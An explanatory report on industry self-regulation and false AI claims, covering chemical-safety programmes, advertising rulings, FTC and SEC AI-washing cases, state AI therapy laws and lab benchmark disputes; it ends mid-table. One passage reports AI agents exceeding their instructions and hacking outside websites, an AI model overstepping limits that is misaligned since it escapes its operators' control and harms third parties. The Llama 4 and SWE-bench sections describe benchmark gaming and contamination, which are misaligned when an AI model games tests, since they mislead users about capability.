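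Those results could mean that the programme had failed, or that it had attracted firms that would have found it hard to improve anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations using 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example in which local pressure forces a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey to clean up. This makes it cheaper for the whole company to join, so a Dow plant in Louisiana becomes a member too.

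With this method they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of that decline. The method could make the programme look worse than it was if companies under pressure in one state moved dirty production to another. Even so, neither study supports the idea that membership reduced pollution.

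The programme looks better on accidents. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, compared 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but they are so far apart that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

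One possible explanation is that an explosion, unlike a small increase in routine pollution, is expensive for the company that has it and frightens the public about the whole industry, so companies had strong reasons to share advice on preventing explosions.

### What happened when outside auditors arrived

From 2005 the American programme required members to have outside auditors certify them, but researchers have not found that this worked. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant change in accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

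Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a small benefit. But the auditors mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have an excellent system and still set a very modest target.

Some evidence is more favourable. Andrew King, who co-wrote the critical study of 2000, later reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The industry's own figures, in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), show that members cut sulphur oxides by 45 per cent after 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 per cent. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14 per cent in that time, which may explain the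 increase. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, neither change shows the programme's effect.

### How the advertising industry judges AI claims

Pizza Hut first took its complaint about Papa John's slogan to an American body called the National Advertising Division (NAD). A competitor can pay to challenge an advertisement, or NAD can open a case itself. The advertiser must then produce its evidence, much as it would under the FTC's substantiation rule. NAD's lawyers decide which claims the evidence supports and recommend changes to the rest. The advertiser can appeal to a review board.

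NAD cannot fine anyone or order a refund. If a company refuses to take part or to follow a decision, NAD can refer the case to the FTC and announce the referral. NAD has long reported that more than nine in ten advertisers comply, which is a high rate for a voluntary system. But a company loses little by withdrawing an advertisement that has already influenced customers.

The Apple case shows that self-regulation can come too late. When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, its website described a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence under the words "Available Now." Apple released several of these features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and it postponed an improved version of its assistant, Siri. In April 2025, the National Advertising Division concluded that Apple had lacked support for the claims when it first made them and that its footnotes were not clear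 enough (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). Apple disagreed with part of the decision but promised to follow it. By then, most of the features existed and many people had already bought the phone.

The decision cost Apple no money. But customers who sued over its Apple Intelligence claims reached a $250 million settlement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). The law firm adds that there are still few consumer class actions about AI washing, but many NAD cases and regulatory actions.

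Microsoft's case concerned a subtler claim. The company had advertised that 67 per cent of users said its assistant Copilot made them more productive after 6 weeks, 70 per cent after 10 weeks and 75 per cent after more than 10 weeks. The users had apparently said so, but BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025) explains that NAD thought the study showed how productive people felt, and so was not a good fit for an objective claim about productivity. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

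The National Advertising Division (NAD) opened this case itself, according to its full decision, *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that NAD objected to some claims but accepted several about what the assistant could do. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations, according to TweakTown's *Industry watchdog tells Microsoft it must change Copilot advertising relating to productivity*. Copilot stayed on sale, and Microsoft could keep advertising the functions it had evidence for, so the decision did not interfere with legitimate uses.

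### Does a shared reputation make companies behave?

Self-regulation plausibly works when an industry's members share one reputation, outsiders can verify what they do, and expulsion seriously harms them. The four cases best support the third condition, provided it is broadened to include other serious penalties.

A shared reputation seems to explain why companies set up such bodies better than it explains whether the bodies work. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but each could still benefit from the programme while leaving the expensive improvements to others. A shared reputation isn't always necessary, either. A company that takes a rival to NAD usually wants to stop the rival from winning customers with a false claim, regardless of advertising's reputation.

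Verification helped only when the results reached someone who could punish the company. The public cannot see INPO's grades, but the insurer and other chief executives can, and the regulator hears about serious problems. In the chemical industry, the public could see reports of each plant's toxic emissions, which federal law had required since 1987. Yet members of the industry's programme did not improve faster than non-members, and no insurer or regulator had tied a penalty to the programme's codes.

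Industry funding does not always make a checker lenient. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is funded by its members' fees, but lenient inspections would endanger all of those members. The American Medical Association, by contrast, came to rely on drug companies' advertising, and a lenient drug council would have brought in more of it.

The nuclear industry also had advantages that few others share. It had few companies, their reactors were similar in design and at fixed sites, and most of the companies were local monopolies with no reason to hide good ideas from each other. The oil spill commission thought a version for the oil industry would need changes because drilling companies are more varied and guard their technology from competitors. Wolak and Taylor argue that, even in nuclear power, changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between safety and companies'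 finances.

### Can self-regulation keep stronger laws away?

Critics object that industries create these bodies to avoid outside regulation. The political scientist Michael Givel used the chemical association's once confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. King later found that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about chemicals. If concern fell more than the danger did, the programme was itself a kind of safety claim without enough evidence.

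The oil spill commission describes two cases in which the government relied on voluntary arrangements and regretted it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Federal regulators also relied on power companies' voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

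It is less certain that voluntary plans prevented better laws in these cases. Political opposition had already blocked rules on coal ash before regulators deferred to the industry's plan, so without the plan there might have been no rules at all. The threat of a law can also make self-regulation work. In a theoretical model by Na Li Dawson and Kathleen Segerson, some companies cut pollution even while others do nothing, because they would lose more if the voluntary programme failed and the government stepped in. But this works only while companies believe the government would act.

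The nuclear industry may soon test this. In April 2026 Camacho reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to reduce inspections at power plants, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Every existing nuclear utility belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but membership is voluntary. Of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the government would regulate small reactors.

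## How do regulators treat false claims about AI products?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the same law to AI as to any other product, and it can take up a case when an advertiser defies the National Advertising Division. The FTC brought 13 cases over false or unsupported AI claims between 2024 and August 2026, mostly against small companies. It usually left the product on sale and restricted what the seller could say about it. Some states have gone further in health care and regulate how AI is used. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, while Utah lets AI systems prescribe certain medicines under supervision that loosens over time.

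### Old law, new products

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without mentioning any particular technology, so the substantiation rule covers chatbots as well as heart monitors. Claims can also be implicit. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a financial firm that names its software "NeuralAdvisor", which suggests that the software uses AI even if the firm denies it in the small print.

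Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, as Pizza Hut did. If a company calls a product "AI-powered" and it contains no AI, the claim is literally false, and the court can presume that it deceived buyers. Words like "smart" or "adaptive" are harder to challenge, because the competitor usually has to show with a survey what buyers took them to mean.

The FTC cannot easily get refunds for consumers when a company has broken only the FTC Act. It must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. This gives the agency a strong reason to settle, and most of what is publicly known about these cases comes from allegations that no court has tested.

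### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that rated how likely it was that AI had written each sentence of a text. The company advertised the tool as 98.3 per cent accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and said its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the model behind the tool. They made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online. The 98.3 per cent was a real result, but for academic text. The students also published results for other kinds of writing, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5 per cent and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers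 typically submitted.

Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss", and the FTC's announcement gave its accuracy on general text as 53 per cent. Both statements are harsher than the complaint. If the students' test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, and the figures of 53.2 per cent accuracy on AI text and 74.5 per cent overall both come from that test, the model missed almost half of the AI texts but correctly identified nearly 96 per cent of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would label half of the human texts as AI.

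Even that error rate would be dangerous in a classroom. If 50 of 1,000 essays came from AI, the tool would flag about 27 of them, along with about 40 essays students wrote themselves. Most of its flags would be wrong, the same problem that made polygraph screening unreliable. The 98.3 per cent claim was unsupported on either reading of the numbers.

The FTC proposed an order against Workado in April 2025 and approved it on August 28, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars the company from advertising how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and the order generally lasts 20 years. Workado paid no fine, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

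This remedy is light and well targeted. Workado can keep selling the detector, and could presumably advertise the 98.3 per cent figure again if it limited the claim to research abstracts. But the order came late, after the company had used the claim for as long as 19 months and then dropped it from its website around June 2024.

Mufarrige also argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers. Akerlof made the same argument about dishonest sellers in "The Market for 'Lemons'". A rival that honestly advertised 75 per cent accuracy would have looked much worse than Workado.

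### Thirteen cases, mostly against small sellers

The FTC began its campaign in September 2024 by announcing five cases under the name "Operation AI Comply". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 AI-washing cases from 2024 to May 2026, and Troutman Pepper Locke gave the same number in late August. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, presumably using a looser definition. The table shows five of the better-known cases.

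| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its service was "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested the service against human lawyers | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers and a ban on such claims without evidence | Charged September 2024, final order January 2025 |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items | The scanners missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife, and stopped people carrying ordinary objects | A ban on unsupported claims, and 60 days for some schools to cancel contracts | November 2024 |
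| Air AI | Its AI worked on its own and could replace staff | Buyers did not get what they paid for, and some lost as much as $250,000 | A ban on selling business opportunities | Charged August 2025, settled 2026 |
| Growth Cave | Its software would automate "nearly 100%" of running an online course | Users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand | A ban on misrepresenting what AI would do for a product | Settled January 2026 |
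| Cox Media Group (CMG) | Its AI listened to conversations near smart devices and aimed advertisements accordingly | It used no voice data and resold email lists | $930,000, shared with two partner firms, and a ban on such claims | Charged May 2026, final orders August 2026 |

Most of the defendants are small, and several sold "business opportunities", schemes that promise an income from an online shop or course. These cases mainly involve old sales pitches that now mention AI. The trade site Everything-PR reports that Growth Cave cost its customers nearly $50 million, and that the AI claim was only one of several allegations. The defendants' customers were often small firms too. Seven of the last eight cases involved claims made to other businesses, according to DLA Piper.

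None of the companies in the table is a frontier lab. This is only weak evidence that large developers exaggerate less, because small sellers tend to make specific promises that investigators can easily disprove and, unlike large developers, can rarely afford a long fight. Disputes about Microsoft's and Apple's AI advertising went to the National Advertising Division.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. The agency declined to give details, so it isn't clear whether it is also examining what the companies told customers.

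Cox, like James Vicary with his hidden popcorn messages, appealed to advertisers by claiming a sinister power over consumers that it did not have. Cox also claimed that consumers had opted in, when at most they had clicked through an app's compulsory terms. The FTC noted that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would also have broken the law. Unlike the congressmen of 1957, the FTC checked whether the product worked, and it punished the false claim without writing a rule against the imaginary technology.

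### Rytr and the case against punishing tools

The FTC's case against Rytr, one of the original five, concerned the product's output rather than lies about the product. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose many uses included drafting customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews with facts the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews.

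A year later the FTC, by then under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cancelled that settlement by 2 votes to 0. Ferguson had dissented from the original case. FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the law holds a supplier responsible for a customer's deception in at least three situations:

- The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
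- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found that Rytr fitted none of them. Nobody had alleged that any false review was published, and an honest customer could use the tool to write a first draft. Ferguson had argued that the theory would equally condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers".

The lack of any published review is the stronger argument. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil does not invent details about a shampoo the writer has never used. The original commissioners' worry was reasonable, but their remedy prevented honest uses of the tool as well as dishonest ones. A narrower remedy would have required the tool to use only facts supplied by the customer. The decision also had a political motive, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the agency to look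 for orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The FTC did not weaken the rule against overclaiming when it cancelled the Rytr order. In the Cox case, it charged the two partner firms with supplying misleading sales material, which is the first of the three situations.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed extending the law of deception, so that a developer could be guilty if it secretly steered its AI's answers away from accuracy. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978, and that Congress then cut back the agency's powers. The 2026 proposal would be much harder to apply fairly than the rule used against Workado. Anyone can count the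 texts a detector gets wrong, but on many disputed questions officials would first have to decide which answer was accurate.

### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said that it used clients' personal data to help its AI predict which companies would succeed. In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it had not done so, but it kept making similar claims. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

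Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that its AI could complete online purchases without human help except in unusual cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, and the SEC also sued him. They alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of workers, many of them in the Philippines, were filling in the orders by hand. Nate's investors had less chance of finding out than ScaleFactor's customers, who could see the errors in their books, because Nate's purchases went through.

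### One error in 100,000

Texas used its own consumer law against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI that summarised patients' records for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. This claim, that the AI almost never invented something dangerous, was nearly impossible to verify.

Such a claim requires a great deal of evidence. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checked 100,000 summaries would still have a 37 per cent chance of finding no severe error. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. (In general, if *n* cases contain no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.) The result would also depend on what the company counted as "severe".

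The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024, saying that the error rates it had advertised were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or hire an independent auditor to check them. It also had to warn hospitals about known harmful uses of its software. The hospitals could keep the software and would get information that would help them judge it. But Texas did not publish its own error rate, so it remained unclear from the settlement how safe the software's summaries had been.

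### What Apple's customers may get

Private lawsuits can cost a large company far more than any of these orders. Apple settled one for $250 million over AI features it advertised before they were ready. The settlement covers roughly 37 million iPhones bought between June 2024 and March 2025. Eligible owners could receive between $25 and $95 per device, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Even before lawyers' fees, $250 million would cover only 10 million devices at $25 each, so the settlement can pay that minimum only if most owners don't file a claim.

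Apple's settlement is still more than 250 times what Cox and its partners paid. Apple's AI existed, unlike Cox's, so the amount reflects the number of buyers more than the degree of exaggeration.

### The "hallucination-free" legal tools

Sometimes researchers expose an overclaim and no regulator acts. By 2024 the two main American legal publishers were selling AI research tools that looked up real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested these claims with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it.

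Lexis+ AI hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on about 33 per cent. The Westlaw tool, for example, invented a passage in the federal bankruptcy rules. GPT-4, which had no legal database to consult, hallucinated on 43 per cent, so looking up documents reduced errors but did not eliminate them. LexisNexis could answer that it had promised only that the linked citations were real, but a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably expect more. The researchers chose some questions to be difficult, so a lawyer doing routine work would have seen fewer errors.

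Those figures are for 2024 products, and AI has improved greatly since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison in which three legal AI tools and ordinary ChatGPT each answered roughly 80 per cent of 200 research questions accurately, against about 71 per cent for lawyers. The comparison did not include the Lexis and Westlaw tools, so it did not show how much they had improved. The results were impressive, but it would still have been false to call the tested tools "hallucination-free".

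### Illinois bans AI therapy

The rules discussed so far apply to statements about products. In August 2025 Illinois went further with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which restricts the product itself. The act bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

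Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but need a client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist, make treatment decisions by itself or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

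Vendors' claims were one cause of the Act. Some companies had marketed chatbots as therapists or counsellors, and psychologists had complained that users could mistake the chatbots for qualified people. Reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice added to the pressure, as did therapists' professional interests. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill, and the state's announcement listed protecting therapists' jobs among the Act's benefits.

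Companies reacted quickly. Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped serving people in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, replaced the description "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care", much as supplement sellers had reworded their labels. People in distress can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot that never claimed to offer therapy, and the Act may lead some of them to do so.

The best argument against the ban is a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. The trial, published in March 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or to join a waiting list. Symptoms among users with depression fell by 51 per cent on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. The trial was small, researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. Still, this was better evidence than most therapy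 apps have. The Illinois Act gives companies with such evidence no way to win approval, a fault it shares with the European ban on reading emotions at work.

### Utah lets the evidence accumulate

A 2024 Utah law, which the state narrowed in 2025, requires a business to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask. Licensed professionals must disclose this without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as those about someone's health. A company also cannot escape liability under consumer law by blaming its AI for a false statement.

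A second 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI before a person first uses them and again after a week's absence. It also bars their makers from selling users' health information. Makers gain some legal protection if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it, which includes involving licensed professionals and testing the product. Illinois offers careful companies no such advantage. However, users cannot tell from the AI disclosure whether a chatbot's advice is good.

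The state's AI office can also suspend particular rules for a company that agrees to supervision. It has done this for Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for people with chronic conditions under a pilot announced in January 2026. The list excludes painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI may renew prescriptions without prior approval.

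A second pilot began in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and similar treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

Here a vendor's claim helped to loosen a rule. Doctronic had told Utah that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. The figure came from the company's own study, did not cover renewals, and measured agreement with doctors rather than outcomes for patients. Utah did not have to accept or reject it, because the first stage of the pilot would produce better evidence about how the AI handled renewals.

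The stages are too short to rule out rare but serious mistakes. By the calculation used for Pieces, 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake show only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent, and 500 show that it is probably below 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for acne cream. It would be less reassuring for renewals of heart medicines, because even after 250 checks without a serious mistake, the true rate could be more than one in every 100 renewals. Neither pilot seems to have produced a published comparison of its patients' health with that of people who saw a doctor.

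## Have AI labs overstated what their models can do?

AI labs have overstated what their models can do several times, but many of their boldest claims, which critics called hype, have come true. The FTC's cases mostly involved small sellers whose products did not do what the sellers advertised, whereas the frontier labs' models can usually do something close to what the labs say. The labs' exaggerations tend to be in a comparison or a date. Test scores and claims about people's work have needed the most correction. Claims of mathematical discovery have become much more reliable since 2025, partly because computers can now check many of the proofs.

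### The two versions of Llama 4

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark score can be misleading if the model's training data included the questions or answers (contamination), or if the developer ran many tests and published only the flattering results (selective reporting).

Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks AI models by asking users to choose the better of two anonymous answers to their questions. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second. But Meta had entered a version that the public could not download. The site's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The customised version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The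 Decoder (2025). *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*, published by AiNews, reports that the public version later ranked below several older models.

In Meta's partial defence, the site did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away. Workado had similarly used a real result, its 98.3 per cent, to advertise something else. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he left the company that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was criticising Meta on many points at the time, but the public version's poor ranking supports him on this one.

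### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few large companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, because it varies with which users happen to vote and what they ask. If a company enters only one model, its score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of many scores is likely to overstate how good the model is.

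The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. By a rough calculation, if a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

Real versions of a model differ in quality, so a company that tests 27 may also find one that is truly better, and it does nothing wrong by releasing that one. The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. That score would still reflect luck in the earlier tests unless they also tested the chosen model again.

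Singh and colleagues could not measure what Meta gained because they could not see how its private versions had scored. Some of them also worked for Cohere, a competitor that had entered its own models. Their training experiment is harder to dispute. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The change helped only a little on other tasks, so the model had mostly learned what Arena voters like.

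### The coding test that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in 2024, and labs routinely quoted their scores when they launched a model. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores that month, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why.

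The test both understated and overstated what models could do. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. Flaws like this made models look worse than they were. If all of the roughly 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could not score above about 84 per cent.

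Contamination made the models look better. The problems and their fixes were public, so the models' training data included some of them. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of the original fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that was in the software's release notes but not in the task.

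A lab that quoted its SWE-bench Verified score in 2024 probably believed it, although the tasks came from public code and the risk was obvious. A lab that quotes the score today as a measure of coding skill is overclaiming, because the evidence against it is now public. The research group Epoch AI marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Ten problems that were already solved

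The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Mark Sellke had written, more carefully, that the ten were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

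Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. On his site "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Finding those papers was useful, but Weil had described it as something much more impressive. He deleted the post, and the researchers admitted their mistake, according to The Decoder.

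Some critics then read too much into the blunder. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as a sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Seven months later, an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem that really was open. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) dates the announcement to May 2026. The model's proof was 18 pages long, and according to Epoch AI, a computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines of code.

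### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the model produced most of the results in response to a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro setting.

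OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated one and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The withdrawn papers were a very small share of the release and did not change the overall picture. After the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They specialize in computer-checked mathematics and are deeply worried about some of the proposed uses for it, so they had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

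OpenAI also reported its results more fully than it had in the summer. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to long-standing problems, and Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October it disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Chatbot Arena's private tests had hidden the number of attempts behind a success.

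### How a computer checks a proof

Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians usually have to trust one another because no one person can check every result they rely on. AI makes this harder by producing proofs faster than experts can read them, and some of the proofs are wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems. Experts thought at least five were probably correct but found a mistake in one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

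Lean, a programming language for mathematics, reduces the need to trust a proof's author. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that outsiders can run the check themselves, or export the proof and check it with separate software. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on what either stood to gain from it.

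Readers still have to check that the code proves the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A Lean translation that overlooks this is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but another mistake might produce a true theorem that is much easier to prove than the real one.

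About 45 per cent of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture in algebra, a question open since 1960, but its code covers a narrower result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who heard that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. The company could prevent this by stating beside each paper which theorem the computer checked.

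Buyers in Akerlof's market cannot tell good products from bad ones. That problem largely disappears for a theorem that Lean has checked, because anyone with a big enough computer can tell whether the proof is good. Getting access to such a computer can be difficult, however. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the check described in the Xena post was not possible until Anthropic provided a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

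### Doctors without textbooks

Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so claims about diagnosis depend on how researchers set up the comparison. In 2025 Microsoft announced that its system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed complex cases "four times more accurately" than doctors, in Mikhail's words (*Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, 2025). According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the system imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

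Microsoft's comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that all 21 doctors were generalists, and that Microsoft did not let them use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. A generalist with a puzzling case would normally use at least one of these.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a new study in *Science*, in which the physicians could consult reference materials.

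| Study | Cases | AI correct | Doctors correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Difficult journal cases, doctors without references | 85% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
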